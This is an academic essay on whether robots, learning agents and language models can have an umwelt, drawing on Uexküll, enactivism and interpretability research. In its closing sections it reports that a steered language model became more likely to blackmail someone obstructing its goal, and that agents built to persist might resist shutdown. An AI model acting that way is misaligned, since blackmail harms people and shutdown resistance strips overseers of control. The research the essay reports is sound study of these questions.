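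The second half of the objection rests on a confusion between being insufficient and explaining too little. A sufficient condition for an umwelt is supposed to bring an umwelt with it, so felt concern can still be sufficient if it brings a subject too. It is fair to complain that felt concern doesn't explain how there comes to be a subject, but Downes made a different complaint, that the features were not sufficient.

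But felt concern may not be sufficient either. If a creature felt only thirst, the thirst would be unpleasant, take up all its attention and bear on its need for water. All three features would be present and felt, yet the creature would perceive no water, no ground and no direction in which to go, so it would be a subject with hardly any world. A defender could require the features to apply to things in the surroundings, as Mitchell's phrase "things in the environment" suggests. But then the creature must also perceive those things as outside itself, which the three features don't provide.

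The dilemma also leaves out the possibility that things might matter to a system because its own survival depends on them, whether or not it feels anything. Potter and Mitchell hold a view of this kind, in which good and bad are relative to the persistence of the whole organism, and an organism can act for reasons without being conscious of them. This requires an individual whose survival is at stake, which could be a bacterium, but it doesn't require experience. So if having something to lose is enough to make things matter, a system could have the three features in a stronger sense than the thermostat does, without feeling anything.

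## Whether life or experience is the missing condition

The charging robot has valence, salience and relevance in the functional sense, yet it is hard to believe it lives in a world of its own. It is not alive, and as far as anyone can tell it experiences nothing, so either life or experience could be the condition that Downes did not name. Uexküll did not separate the two, because he thought every living cell was a subject. But a bacterium is alive and may well experience nothing, so each condition needs its own argument.

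### The machine and its operator

Von Uexküll asks whether the tick is a machine or a machine operator. He imagines a physiologist who calls her a machine because her sense organs let in only certain stimuli, her muscles move her, her nerves connect the two, and there is no operator. A biologist replies that, on the contrary, the tick consists entirely of operators and has no machine parts.

Uexküll's evidence is that living tissue responds in its own way whatever the stimulus. A muscle contracts whether it is pinched, given an electric shock or exposed to acid. The optic nerve produces a sensation of light even when the stimulus is pressure on the eyeball. A bell's clapper, by contrast, rings the bell only if something swings it. If it is heated or exposed to acid, it behaves like any other piece of metal. *A stroll through the worlds of robots and animals* (Ziemke and Sharkey, 2001) traces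 this argument to the nineteenth-century physiologist Johannes Müller. Uexküll concluded that each living cell perceives and acts, and is therefore a small subject.

A photodiode, the silicon light sensor used in cameras, also responds in its own way. It produces an electric current when light falls on it, but heat and X-rays produce current too, and the camera records all of it as light. A long exposure with a warm camera therefore has bright specks where there was no light, much as a blow to the eye makes people see stars. If turning every stimulus into one kind of response made something a subject, each of the millions of photodiodes in a camera would be a subject.

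Uexküll could not distinguish the photodiode from a muscle by pointing out that it also warms up and expands as any silicon does, because a muscle also warms up as any meat does. A better reply is that the energy for a contraction comes from the muscle, not from the pinch. This is also true of a mousetrap, where a light touch releases energy stored in a spring. But somebody has to reset the mousetrap, whereas a muscle restores its own energy supply and replaces its own worn-out proteins. This seems to be a real difference between living tissue and the sensor, though it concerns how the muscle maintains itself rather than how it responds to stimuli.

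The argument also doesn't show that the tick is a single subject, because even if every cell in it were an operator, the tick might still be many subjects. Uexküll knew that the parts of an animal cooperate to different degrees in different species. He called the sea urchin a "reflex republic", and wrote that its legs move the animal, whereas a running dog moves its legs.

### Systems that make themselves

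The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela defined life as self-maintenance, which they called autopoiesis, or self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that make the parts that carry them out. A cell's enzymes, for example, help to make its membrane, which holds the enzymes together so that they can keep working. Ziemke and Sharkey explain that an ordinary regulator keeps a single variable, such as temperature, constant, while an autopoietic system keeps its own organisation constant. A car is not autopoietic, since processes outside the car make its parts.

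The philosopher Hans Jonas had already argued in the 1960s that metabolism gives an organism a concern with its own existence. A stone lasts by staying as it is, but an organism lasts only by constantly exchanging its matter with its surroundings, so it needs things from them. Varela and the philosopher Evan Thompson combined the two ideas in the theory of sense-making, which is central to the kind of enactivism at issue here. In outline, the argument is:

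1. An organism exists only as long as it keeps producing itself.
2. Some things around it help it to do this and others hinder it, whether or not anyone is watching.
3. So some things are good for the organism and others are bad for it.
4. If the organism treats them differently on that account, they have meaning for it, and it is making sense of its surroundings.

Sugar is food for a bacterium because the bacterium's metabolism can use it, not because of sugar's chemistry alone. This gives enactivists a principled way to distinguish a bacterium from a thermostat, since a cold house neither helps nor hinders the thermostat in producing itself.

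The third step is open to doubt. A candle flame melts wax, draws it up the wick and burns it, and the heat melts more wax. The flame lasts only while this continues, and a draught can put it out. Yet it would be odd to say that draughts are bad for the flame in a sense that gives it a point of view. Enactivists can reply that a flame doesn't make its own wax or build a boundary around itself. They can also point out that it does nothing to counter the draught, but the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2005 that self-production alone doesn't guarantee the ability to respond to threats either.

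### Di Paolo's repair

A system either produces itself or has stopped, so self-production can distinguish life from death but not a good life from a bad one. Suppose a cell dies when its energy reserve reaches zero, and two cells each have three units left. One is losing a unit an hour and will be dead in three hours, while the other is gaining a unit an hour. Both are producing themselves now, so by that standard neither is doing better than the other.

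To solve this, Di Paolo adds a further condition, which he calls adaptivity. An adaptive system can detect whether it is moving towards or away from the limits of its survival, and can act to reverse a dangerous trend. If e is the cell's energy reserve, the cell must stay where e > 0. When e is low, an adaptive cell responds differently depending on whether e is falling (de/dt < 0) or rising (de/dt > 0). If e is falling, the cell might search for food or stop growing. Being close to the limit and still approaching it is now worse than being close to it and recovering, and the cell's own behaviour reflects the difference.

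Real bacteria seem to meet at least some of this condition, since an *E. coli* cell's metabolic state changes how it swims. The charging robot meets part of it too, and an engineer could easily make it respond to how fast its charge is changing as well as to the level. But the robot doesn't produce itself, so its charge can't measure how well it is doing so. On Di Paolo's view sense-making requires both self-production and regulation, which rules out the robot and would also rule out a cell that produced itself but could not respond to its own decline.

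*Living systems* criticises this form of enactivism and names Varela, Thompson and Di Paolo as its most notable exponents. One difficulty for their view is that organisms do not always act to survive. Uexküll's tick dies once she has fed on a mammal and laid her eggs. If only her own survival made things good for her, the mammal would have value only if the meal lengthened her life, and laying eggs would have none. Zlatev's *A hierarchy of meaning systems based on value* partly avoids this problem by basing value on the preservation of an individual's life "and its kin". But then some things are good for the tick without contributing to her self-production, which was supposed to explain why anything was good for her.

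It is also hard to define what it means for a system to have its own stakes. If it is enough that its continued existence depends on what it does, a robot lawnmower beside a pond has them, since it will be ruined if it drives in. Enactivists need the stricter idea that the system must keep working to exist at all. This excludes the lawnmower, which, like the charging robot, can stand idle for years and start again. (Some bacteria form spores that can lie dormant for years with almost no metabolism, so even this is not a perfectly sharp line. Enactivists can say that a spore is a product of self-production and has the means to resume it.)

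### Emmeche's two arguments

Emmeche contrasts two arguments that start from different premises. The first holds that an umwelt requires only a functional cycle and that Grey Walter's robot tortoise Elmer has one, so Elmer has an umwelt. The second holds that an umwelt requires something that is already a subject before it processes any signals, and that only living things are subjects in this way, so Elmer has none. Critics say the second argument assumes its conclusion. Emmeche similarly charges the first with assuming that describing the flow of information through a device explains an experienced world, which is what its opponents doubt.

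In both arguments, then, the first premise carries most of the dispute, and each side needs independent reasons for its own.

Emmeche looks for such reasons in the theory of signs of the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. In this theory, every sign includes a quality, as a sensation of red includes redness, and a quality that works as a sign is called a "qualisign". Emmeche argues that when an animal recognises a predator, it sorts a pattern into a type, but the recognition also feels like something, perhaps unpleasant. If an umwelt consists of signs like these, a robot needs qualisigns to have one.

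He doesn't believe that artefacts can have them, but adds that this depends on what an artefact is made of and how its parts work together. He thinks the signs inside a cell need the cell's particular molecules, so the same pattern of activity in another material would not be the same process. Yet he allows that a device as flexible as living tissue might have real signs of its own. It would have an umwelt only if those signs formed a single, coherent experience. He therefore concludes that existing robots lack an umwelt, but he doesn't rule out one for future robots.

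Emmeche does not think life is sufficient for an umwelt. He is fairly confident that any animal with a central nervous system has one, including the tick, but he says that single-celled organisms such as protozoa lack a "genuine" one. Jakob von Uexküll, by contrast, described the umwelt of *Paramecium*, a single cell that swims about and backs away from obstacles. So although Emmeche's negative argument appeals to life, his view of what has an umwelt depends mainly on experience.

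Emmeche also suggests that an animal's experience helps to organise its movements, and that without experience no system could move with the full grace of the higher animals. He calls this claim "not yet proven and maybe in principle unverifiable". In 2001 he could say that no robot came close to a person at catching a ball. If a robot did match an animal's grace, his supporters could either give up the claim or conclude that the robot had experiences, and the robot's movements would not show which response was right.

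### How far robots resemble organisms

Ziemke and Sharkey start from the differences Uexküll saw between organisms and machines, and find that robots that learn or evolve have blurred several of them.

| Uexküll's claim about machines | What adaptive robots do | What Ziemke and Sharkey think is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| They follow fixed rules, and their past does not change how they react | They learn, so the same stimulus can have a different effect later | A designer starts the learning and judges whether it has succeeded |
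| Only physical causes move them, and they use no signs | They develop internal signals that their designers did not choose and may not understand | The signals serve no need of the robot's |
| A builder makes the parts first and then assembles them | Some control systems divide a task among their own parts as they adapt | The process starts with manufactured parts and a program, not with a single living cell |

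In one experiment, robots invented a shared vocabulary. When two robots met, each turned in a full circle to scan its surroundings, and they then focused on the same thing, such as a nearby box. If only one had a word for it, the other learned that word. If neither did, they made one up. Over many meetings, the words spread through the group. But the robots used them only for labelling. For Uexküll, a sign guides what an animal does, so these words would hardly have been signs.

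A robot can follow the song of a male cricket, as a female cricket does, but Ziemke and Sharkey say nobody would suggest that it does so in order to mate. The song is part of the cricket's "life-task", to use Uexküll's term, but the robot has no such task, and only the people watching can say whether it has succeeded. Ziemke and Sharkey add that robots don't assimilate anything from their surroundings. This is true even of a robot that recharges itself, because electricity never becomes part of its motors or chassis in the way that food becomes part of a bacterium.

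Ziemke and Sharkey's most general argument is that nobody can put autonomy into a system from outside if the system does not already contain it. As it stands, this argument is too strong, because the first organisms came from matter that was not alive, so autonomy must be able to arise where there was none. They could reply that nobody put autonomy into those organisms. But if the right chemical conditions once produced autonomous systems by accident, it is hard to see why a chemist who set up the same conditions on purpose would get something less autonomous.

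The semiotician Winfried Nöth held that a machine's goals always come from the engineer who designed it and the user who switches it on. Ziemke (2002), in *On the epigenesis of meaning in robots and organisms*, tests this view on a harder case, a hypothetical robot with a childlike body that a family buys. The robot learns the names of the people, the dog and the objects in the house. It then picks up new words from the neighbours' children without the family's knowledge, and perhaps goes to school. Eventually its behaviour becomes indistinguishable from a person's. Nöth's claim is natural for a thermostat, but much less so for a robot that has learned from people its designer never met.

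The linguist Jordan Zlatev reached the opposite conclusion to Nöth. *The epigenesis of meaning in human beings, and possibly in robots* (2001) argues that there is no good reason to think only living things can have states that are about something. A robot with a body, a social life and a development like a human being's might therefore be able to mean what it says.

Ziemke gives two reasons for doubting this. One is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters and so gives sensible answers that he doesn't understand. Searle argued that a computer running a program doesn't understand either, and that putting it inside a robot wouldn't help, because the cameras would only supply more characters to manipulate. Ziemke acknowledges that not everyone accepts this argument. Many of Searle's critics reply that the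 whole system would understand Chinese, even though the man, who is only part of it, doesn't.

Ziemke's other reason is that a robot's body and software are not integrated the way a living body is. Robot bodies do not grow. The human brain also uses constant signals from muscles and joints to maintain a model of the body, which is the centre of the world as we experience it, and Ziemke thinks robots have nothing comparable. This is only partly convincing, since engineers put sensors in robots' joints, and a program can use them to keep track of the limbs. Even if he is right, the difference mainly suggests that a robot's umwelt would be unlike ours. It does not show that the robot would have none, since a tick also differs from us and still has an umwelt.

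Ziemke concludes that robots with "dead" hardware and computer programs will not develop meaning of their own, however long they learn. He does not think artificial minds are impossible, but suggests that the more natural way to make one would be to build artificial systems that produce and maintain themselves. He expects these would be nothing like people.

### Functionalist replies

In *UMWELTS and Artificial Devices*, Gudwin replies to Emmeche that robots lack umwelten only because biologists have defined the term to require an organism. He replaces "biological needs" with "internal objectives" and "sense organs" with "sensory and actuative devices", and then sees no problem in giving robots umwelten. He accepts that organisms differ fundamentally from machines, but denies that this difference has anything to do with having an umwelt.

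Gudwin also accuses Emmeche of confusing the umwelt with a system's internal representation of it. If a system can detect green things but not red ones, its umwelt is the green things, which exist in the world whether or not the system represents them. A robot that only reacts to its sensors would then have an umwelt but no model of it.

This is a clear statement of the detection reading, so it doesn't show that Emmeche is wrong about experience. Gudwin's new definition keeps the old one's reference to the "phenomenal aspect" of the surroundings, but nothing in his argument shows that a robot's surroundings have such an aspect. His argument doesn't use the robot's objectives either, because he says that an umwelt needs only sensors. He adds that a human designer must supply an artificial device's objectives, which is what Nöth and Ziemke objected to.

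A functionalist could answer that complaint differently. Organisms did not choose their goals any more than robots did, because natural selection gave a tick her interest in butyric acid. If that interest can still be the tick's own, a goal that an engineer gave a robot could be the robot's own. The usual response is that evolution has no purposes, so the tick's goals can't be someone else's, whereas the engineer wanted something and built the robot to get it. But farmers bred sheepdogs for their own purpose, herding sheep, and herding still seems to matter to the dog. So a goal that began as someone else's can become the system's own. The difference between the dog and the robot must lie in what each is like now, and self-production is one candidate.

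Functionalists can also deny that self-production is special. If a thing matters to a system because of how it affects the system's behaviour, learning and priorities, then things matter to any system with the right organisation, and metabolism is just one way to achieve it. Enactivists would say that this doesn't explain why the system should care. The functionalist may answer that needing something to survive doesn't explain caring either, since a flame needs oxygen but doesn't care about it. Neither reply settles the matter, but the flame example shows that enactivists cannot explain caring by need alone.

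### Stakes without experience, and experience without stakes

Own stakes and experience are different conditions if a system could have either without the other. The bottom row of this table uses the stricter meaning of own stakes, in which a system must keep working to exist.

| | Experiences something | Experiences nothing, as far as we know |
|---|---|---|
| Has its own stakes | A dog | A bacterium |
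| Has no stakes of its own | A conscious computer that other people maintain (hypothetical) | A weather station |

Some philosophers doubt that anything belongs in the top right-hand cell of the table. Jonas thought that even the simplest life has some inner side. The sense-making argument supports at most a weaker claim, that some things are good for the bacterium and that it acts accordingly. Thompson himself thought it unlikely that the minimal selfhood of a cell involves any subjective experience.

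Zlatev's hierarchy also separates life from experience. He says that the sunlight a plant needs and the chemicals a bacterium consumes are meaningful to them "in a very literal sense", and that both organisms have an umwelt. On his account, emotion appears only with learning, because it helps an animal learn which actions turn out well. He allows that a creature might have meaning, learning and even emotions without consciousness, if emotions are bodily reactions it can have without feeling them.

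Emmeche argues that natural selection cannot act directly on an animal's pain. It can favour an animal that pulls away from harm, but one that pulled away without feeling anything would do just as well. If so, having something to lose does not guarantee experience, even in an animal that is very good at avoiding the loss. This is hard to reconcile with his suggestion that experience makes graceful movement possible. If it does, an animal without experience would move less well, and selection could favour experience through its effects on movement. He can hold both views only if we can imagine an animal that behaves exactly like a feeling one but feels nothing, and no such animal could exist.

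The nearest real case of experience without stakes is a person with locked-in syndrome, who is fully conscious but can move little more than her eyes. If a ventilator and a feeding tube keep her alive, her survival hardly depends on what she does. She still sees the room, recognises her visitors and cares very much how they treat her. So a subject can experience a world without her survival depending on her behaviour. But her cells still produce and maintain themselves, so she is not an example of experience without self-production, and nobody knows of one that everyone would accept.

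The conscious computer would be such an example, but whether a computer could be conscious is disputed. Enactivists who think experience arises from self-production will deny it, while functionalists about experience will say that a computer with the right organisation could be conscious. If the functionalists are right, the computer might experience a world even though technicians replaced its parts and it had to do nothing to survive. It would then have an umwelt on the experiential reading without meeting the enactivists' condition.

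So the missing condition depends on the reading. On the functional reading, a good candidate is that the system has stakes of its own, because this explains how things can matter to the system and not just to its owner. A bacterium then has an umwelt whether or not it feels anything. On the experiential reading, such stakes don't replace experience. They may be necessary for it, as every known case suggests, but all the known cases are organisms, which share self-production simply because they descend from common ancestors.

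### A machine that must maintain itself

Some artificial systems already seem to have something at stake. In the early 1990s the biologist Tom Ray created Tierra, a computer world in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. When memory ran short, the system deleted some programs, and those that made errors tended to be deleted sooner. How long a program lasted therefore depended partly on what it did.

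Emmeche warns against treating a model of life as another instance of life, and he uses Tierra as an example. The warning doesn't settle which features a simulation shares with the real thing, since a simulated storm makes nothing wet but a simulated calculation is still a calculation. Programs in Tierra really were deleted, but they lacked self-production, because they did not make or repair the memory that held them. The computer and its electricity supply maintained that memory, and a program that was not deleted could have stayed unchanged for as long as the machine was on.

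A physical machine could come closer. A machine with 1,000 parts that each last 100 days would have to replace ten parts a day on average. It would make all of them, including the parts of the workshop inside it, from scrap metal that it finds. If it found enough scrap for only eight a day, it would fall behind by two a day. It would track this backlog, and when the backlog grew, it would stop exploring and head for places where it had found scrap before.

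This machine would meet the enactivists' two conditions, since it produces itself and regulates its own viability. Scrap would be good for it as sugar is good for a bacterium. Someone built its first set of parts, but an organism doesn't make its first cell either. After 100 days, only the way the parts work together would remain from the original. To deny that it is capable of sense-making, enactivists would have to show that its material matters, as Emmeche thinks it does for cells, or that building parts from scrap is too unlike metabolism to count.

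If the machine also had valence, salience, relevance and a memory of where the scrap was, it would have an umwelt on the functional reading, and nobody could object that the needs were its owner's. We still would not know whether it experienced the scrapyard. We could not use the argument that works for birds, whose brains share an origin with ours, and the machine's hurrying towards scrap would be evidence only of how much it needed the metal.

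## Robots, learning agents and language models

Nobody has yet built a machine that makes its own parts from scrap, but many robots have to keep their batteries charged. *Turning Away from an Anthropocentric View on Robotics* (Soma and Herstad, 2018) describes the umwelt of a robotic lawnmower that its owners call Roberto. Roberto can detect a cable that marks the edge of the lawn and a guide wire that leads to the charging station. It can also detect collisions, being lifted off the ground, its own charge and the time of day. It can't detect an obstacle without hitting it, so Soma and Herstad call every object in its umwelt a "crash-object".

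The guide wire is always there, but the mower Roberto follows it only on the way to or from the charger. It returns when its battery is low or when its scheduled work for the day is over. The need for charge is the mower's own, at least in the loose sense that it stops without charge, but the schedule serves the owner. The mower follows the wire in both cases, so this behaviour alone doesn't show whose need makes the wire relevant.

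Roberto, the robotic mower, can't detect the apples that fall on the lawn in late summer, so it runs over them, its knives jam, and someone has to free it. The apples affect the mower without being part of its umwelt, as static charge does with the tick. Soma and Herstad contrast this with Uexküll's claim that every animal fits its world completely. They also deny that robots are subjects, and treat words like "perceive" as metaphors when applied to robots. Their mower has an umwelt on the detection reading and simple versions of valence, salience and relevance, but it has no model of the garden, so it does not plan a route round a chair it has already hit.

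### Value, attention and abstraction in learning agents

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, measured as a number. It usually learns a value for each state, which is the total reward it can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

v = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ is a discount factor such as 0.9.

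These values resemble functional valence because they guide behaviour and come in degrees. But valence has a neutral point between good and bad, whereas the sign of these values may mean nothing. If the task never ends and a programmer adds 10 to every reward, then with γ at 0.9 every value rises by 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. A state's value can go from −50 to +50, yet the best action in every state stays the same, because only differences between values affect what the agent does. The sign does matter if the agent can end the task, because stopping brings a total of zero, which is better than continuing only when continuing would bring a negative total.

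The reward usually comes from the designer too. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (Ringstrom and Schrater, 2025) points out that learned values can go out of date when the reward or the world changes. It proposes agents that use no reward and instead learn how likely they are to reach various goals. In one example, a simulated honey badger has to deliver honey and flowers to a friend without dying of thirst. Low hydration could make the lake a more pressing goal without the badger having to relearn the route.

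Attention in a neural network is one candidate for salience. It usually gives pieces of information weights that add up to 1, so more weight for one piece means less for the others. This makes attention competitive, like a priority map. But the weights only determine how much each piece contributes to the next step of a calculation. A large network computes many sets of weights at once, and a piece with a high weight in one set may have little effect on what the system finally does.

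Prioritised replay is a poor match for salience because it determines what an agent rehearses during training, not what takes priority while it is acting, as a sudden noise does for a mouse. The agent stores its past experiences and learns again from some of them, choosing more often those where the outcome differed most from its estimate. An outcome 4 points better than expected gets the same priority as one 4 points worse, so the priority has a size but no direction, like the response of the monkeys' salience neurons. However, an agent that has finished training has no use for replay, while a mouse still has to respond to noises as they happen.

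State abstraction is the closest counterpart to relevance. It treats two states as the same if the difference between them doesn't affect the task. An agent that delivers parcels can ignore the colour of a front door as long as it knows the number. But an agent that discarded door colours during training can't use them if someone later asks it to find the red door.

### Modelling only what affects value

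Engineers often train a model to predict what will happen next as accurately as possible. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent with limited capacity does better to model what it will use for planning. Their definition starts from the way an agent updates its values. Let π be a policy, or rule for choosing actions, and let v be a value function, which gives a number for every state. The updated value of a state s is the average of

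r + γv(s′)

over the actions that π might choose and the next states s′ that might follow, where r is the immediate reward. A model is value equivalent to the real environment, for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of value functions, if it produces the same updates as the environment for all of them. It may be wrong about everything else.

For example, an agent might step left or right along a corridor with 10 positions and walls in one of 5 colours. There are 10 × 5 = 50 states, but colour affects neither movement nor reward. If the policies and value functions ignore colour too, the agent can merge the 50 states into 10. A model of the probabilities of moving between 50 states needs 49 independent numbers for each state and action, or 49 × 50 × 2 = 4,900. With 10 states it needs 9 × 10 × 2 = 180.

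A model that keeps all 50 states can be wrong about colour and still be value equivalent. Suppose the agent steps from position 8 to position 9, gets no reward for the step, and position 9 has a value of 10. With γ at 0.9, the updated value of position 8 is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The walls stay blue, but a model that predicts they will turn red also gives 9. If we also include a value function that gives red walls 2 extra points, the faulty model gives 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 while the real corridor still gives 9, so the model is no longer value equivalent. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and value functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models, until just the perfect model remains, if it was among the candidates.

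If the agent has a camera, the colour of the walls belongs to its umwelt on the detection reading. A value-equivalent model can leave out colour that is irrelevant to the agent's goals, which brings the model closer to an umwelt on the functional reading. But the designers choose the policies and value functions, which determine what the model can ignore, whereas what is relevant to an animal changes with its needs.

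The best-known system of this type is MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). It looked ahead using a model it had learned, whereas its predecessor AlphaZero used the actual rules of each game. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), MuZero's model is trained to predict rewards, values and good choices of action, and does not have to reproduce what the board or screen looks like. Later versions include EfficientZero, which learned from much less play, and Stochastic MuZero, which could handle chance events such as dice rolls.

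Training a model to predict value doesn't guarantee that it will be value equivalent. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) examined how far MuZero's model is value equivalent and how well it supports planning. Although MuZero is designed to plan, the paper concluded that the model's ability to improve on existing choices through planning is rather limited. It suggested that the model may mainly help the network to represent values and policies.

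### Why general agents must contain a model

MuZero's designers gave it a component for learning a model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought agents could do without a model, arguing that the world is its own best model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent must learn a model if it is good enough at a wide enough range of goals.

Their theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, which the agent observes completely. The agent can reach every state from every other and has at least two possible actions, and the probabilities of what follows each action never change. It chooses its actions without randomness and accepts goals of up to n steps, such as "go to the kitchen, then to the garden". A goal may also offer a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 −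 δ times that of the best possible agent, where δ is the largest proportional shortfall allowed.

The agent's choices then reveal how the environment works. Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to some other state. Someone who observes which actions the agent chooses for different goals can estimate P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of up to 11 steps, and at most 0.07 for goals of up to 101 steps.

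The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a push opens a stuck door 70 per cent of the time, and the agent closes the door again after each success. An observer offers the agent two goals for its next ten pushes: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. The agent's first action commits it to one of them. A perfect agent chooses the more likely goal, which is "more than six" when k is 6 (65 per cent) and "at most seven" when k is 7 (62 per cent). Because the agent switches at seven out of ten, the observer can estimate that a push works about 70 per cent of the time, without looking inside the agent.

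This result is stronger than the good regulator theorem, under which a thermostat that always does the same thing counts as a model. An agent that always did the same thing would fail most of the goals in Richens and colleagues' theorem. But they also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a model of this kind. They add that their theorem shows that the agent's choices encode a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

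Real agents don't fully meet the theorem's assumptions. Richens and colleagues trained agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Although these agents failed completely at some goals, the researchers could still recover the probabilities with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can only partly observe. Randomness makes the recovered model less accurate, but an agent can't avoid having one by choosing partly at random. Cifuentes also showed that the agent needs to master far fewer goals than the original theorem requires.

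The agent in the theorem has a world model but need not have valence. It pursues whichever goal somebody gives it, and nothing in the theorem makes one goal matter more to it than another. The charging robot has functional valence but no world model. At least for artificial agents, then, having a world model is a separate condition from valence, salience and relevance.

### Giving an agent something to lose

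Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, propose building agents that can break down, so that things could matter to them. They set two conditions. First, the agent must be part of its environment, so that what happens there can change its sensors, motors or way of choosing actions. Second, the agent must tend to drift towards irrecoverable states unless it acts to prevent this, whereas in most simulations an agent that "dies" starts again.

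They call an agent's ability to avoid those final states its integrity, and connect valence with changes in the integrity the agent predicts. If an agent predicts a 90 per cent chance of still working tomorrow and a leak reduces this to 70 per cent, the change is bad for it. If another agent's chance rises from 30 to 50 per cent, the change is good for it, even though it is still in more danger than the first agent. As with Di Paolo's adaptivity, the direction of change matters.

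Related experiments support parts of the proposal. Christov-Moore and colleagues describe simulated agents that head straight for food when their energy is low but explore when it is not. In another study, two agents each had to keep their own internal state in balance to survive. Agents that could only observe a partner's state did not help it. They helped only when the partner's state was part of what drove them. This is also a difficulty for the hope that agents with fragile bodies will come to care for others, since the researchers had built the partner's need into the agent's drive.

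A sceptic can object that the simulated agent has nothing to lose, because its energy is a number in a program and a programmer can restore a saved copy. Christov-Moore and colleagues reply that death is relative to the agent, which can do nothing itself to recover once it reaches the final state. The agent therefore seems to have its own stakes in the loose sense. It doesn't meet the enactivists' stricter condition, because, like the programs in Tierra, it doesn't maintain the computer that runs it. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge the risk that an agent motivated to keep going might resist being shut down.

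### Emotion concepts in language models

A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and developers then train it to answer as an assistant. It has no body to maintain, so any case that it has an umwelt has to rest on what happens inside it. In an essay for a 2022 course on Uexküll, Murdeshwar reports that ChatGPT denied having an umwelt like an organism's, since it has no body or sense organs. This answer doesn't help much, because a model trained on what people write about computers would probably give it whether or not it was true.

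Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, reviews several studies from 2026 that look inside language models. In one, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read short stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they took the model's average internal activity and subtracted the average for the other emotions to get an "emotion vector", a pattern of activity that goes with that emotion. The vectors differed most along an axis that correlated (0.81) with people's ratings of how pleasant or unpleasant the emotions are. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the model's activity shifted along this axis as the dose rose from safe to dangerous.

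A model might produce such patterns just by recognising topics, since a text that contains the word "rejected" is usually about something bad. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) tested this by reversing the valence while keeping the topic the same. The effect on the models' internal activity also reversed more often than chance would predict. This suggests that the internal activity of the tested models reflects whether something is good or bad, not only its topic.

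Williams accepts that the patterns in these studies have several features of valence. They have a positive and a negative end, they come in degrees, and they respond to the situation without anyone asking the model how it feels. But we would expect the same of a system that only has beliefs about emotions. Valence should also move the system towards more of what is good and less of what is bad.

Researchers can test this by adding a vector to a model's activity while it is writing, a method called steering. In Sofroniew and colleagues' experiments, steering with the "desperate" vector made the model more likely to blackmail someone who stood in the way of its goal. But steering with either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less likely, so the effect did not depend only on whether the emotion was pleasant. Strong steering can also disrupt a model. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations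 in Large Language Models* (2026) found that steering towards joy or anger changed the emotional tone of the text as expected. Text steered towards joy scored 8.45 for coherence, but text steered towards anger scored 2.43, near the bottom of the scale. We may learn little about how a model normally works by studying it in that condition.

Ren and colleagues gave language models a way to end a conversation, and also asked them to compare conversations by how happy each made them. The models tended to end the kinds they rated lower more often, though the link was much stronger in some models than in others. This resembles escape. A choice about whether to stop also gives zero a meaning, as the point between continuing and stopping, which the values of many learning agents lack. Williams points out a simpler explanation, that training may have taught the models which topics are inappropriate,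 which could lead them both to end such conversations and to rate them as less happy. Ren and colleagues didn't test whether directly altering a model's internal state would make it end a conversation.

Han and colleagues trained a small language model to navigate a maze described in text, where one symbol brought a reward and another a penalty. They found an internal direction that distinguished success from failure, and the same direction tracked whether the model got mathematics problems right. Steering the model towards the penalty end made it express doubt about its answers, recheck its reasoning and refuse more requests. Steering had the same effects in models that had not been trained on the maze, so the training seems to have used something already there. Han and colleagues interpret the direction as an estimate of how well the model is doing relative to its goals. Williams replies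 that a cool-headed chess player can keep track of how well they are doing without feeling much pleasure or displeasure.

Gilg and colleagues provide the best evidence for a common currency. They found a direction that tracked how strongly a model preferred each of two tasks, and steering along it could make the model choose a task it would otherwise have rejected. But removing the direction hardly changed the model's ordinary choices, and steering did not work in a larger model. They have therefore found at most part of what produces these choices in one model.

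### World models and a shared workspace

Language models may also represent the situations they write about. Richens and colleagues give the example of work from 2022 that recovered the state of a game board from a network's internal activity. To check that a network uses such a representation, researchers alter it and see whether the network's choices change as if the world had changed. If they do, that is good evidence that the network represents how things are, but it doesn't by itself show that the network can predict what would happen after each possible move, which is what Richens and colleagues mean by a world model.

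Their theorem suggests that a language model that could carry out long tasks reliably enough would need a predictive model of its environment. But a person's computer or a company's records are not a small, fully visible environment with fixed probabilities, and a language model can be good at some long tasks and bad at others. The theorem therefore doesn't show how complete any existing system's model is.

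The three features also have to work together, as the machine with three unconnected modules showed. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported a shared internal workspace in language models, which could meet this requirement if it combined information about what is good, what is urgent and what bears on a goal. It would then resemble the common space that Mitchell describes in animals. But combining information about needs wouldn't give the model needs of its own, and the needs in a conversation may all belong to the user or to a character in a story.

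### Whose concerns are they?

Representing someone's concerns is different from having them. A novelist writing about a starving sailor has to keep track of what the sailor wants, fears and notices, but doesn't have to be hungry. Training on stories should make a language model good at representing characters' concerns.

Sofroniew and colleagues' results strongly support the sceptics. The model used different patterns for the speaker's emotions and the other party's, but it used the same two sets of patterns whether the speaker was the assistant, the user or a fictional character. The centre of these patterns moves to whoever is speaking, as the word "I" does, whereas an ant's homeward vector is always centred on the same ant.

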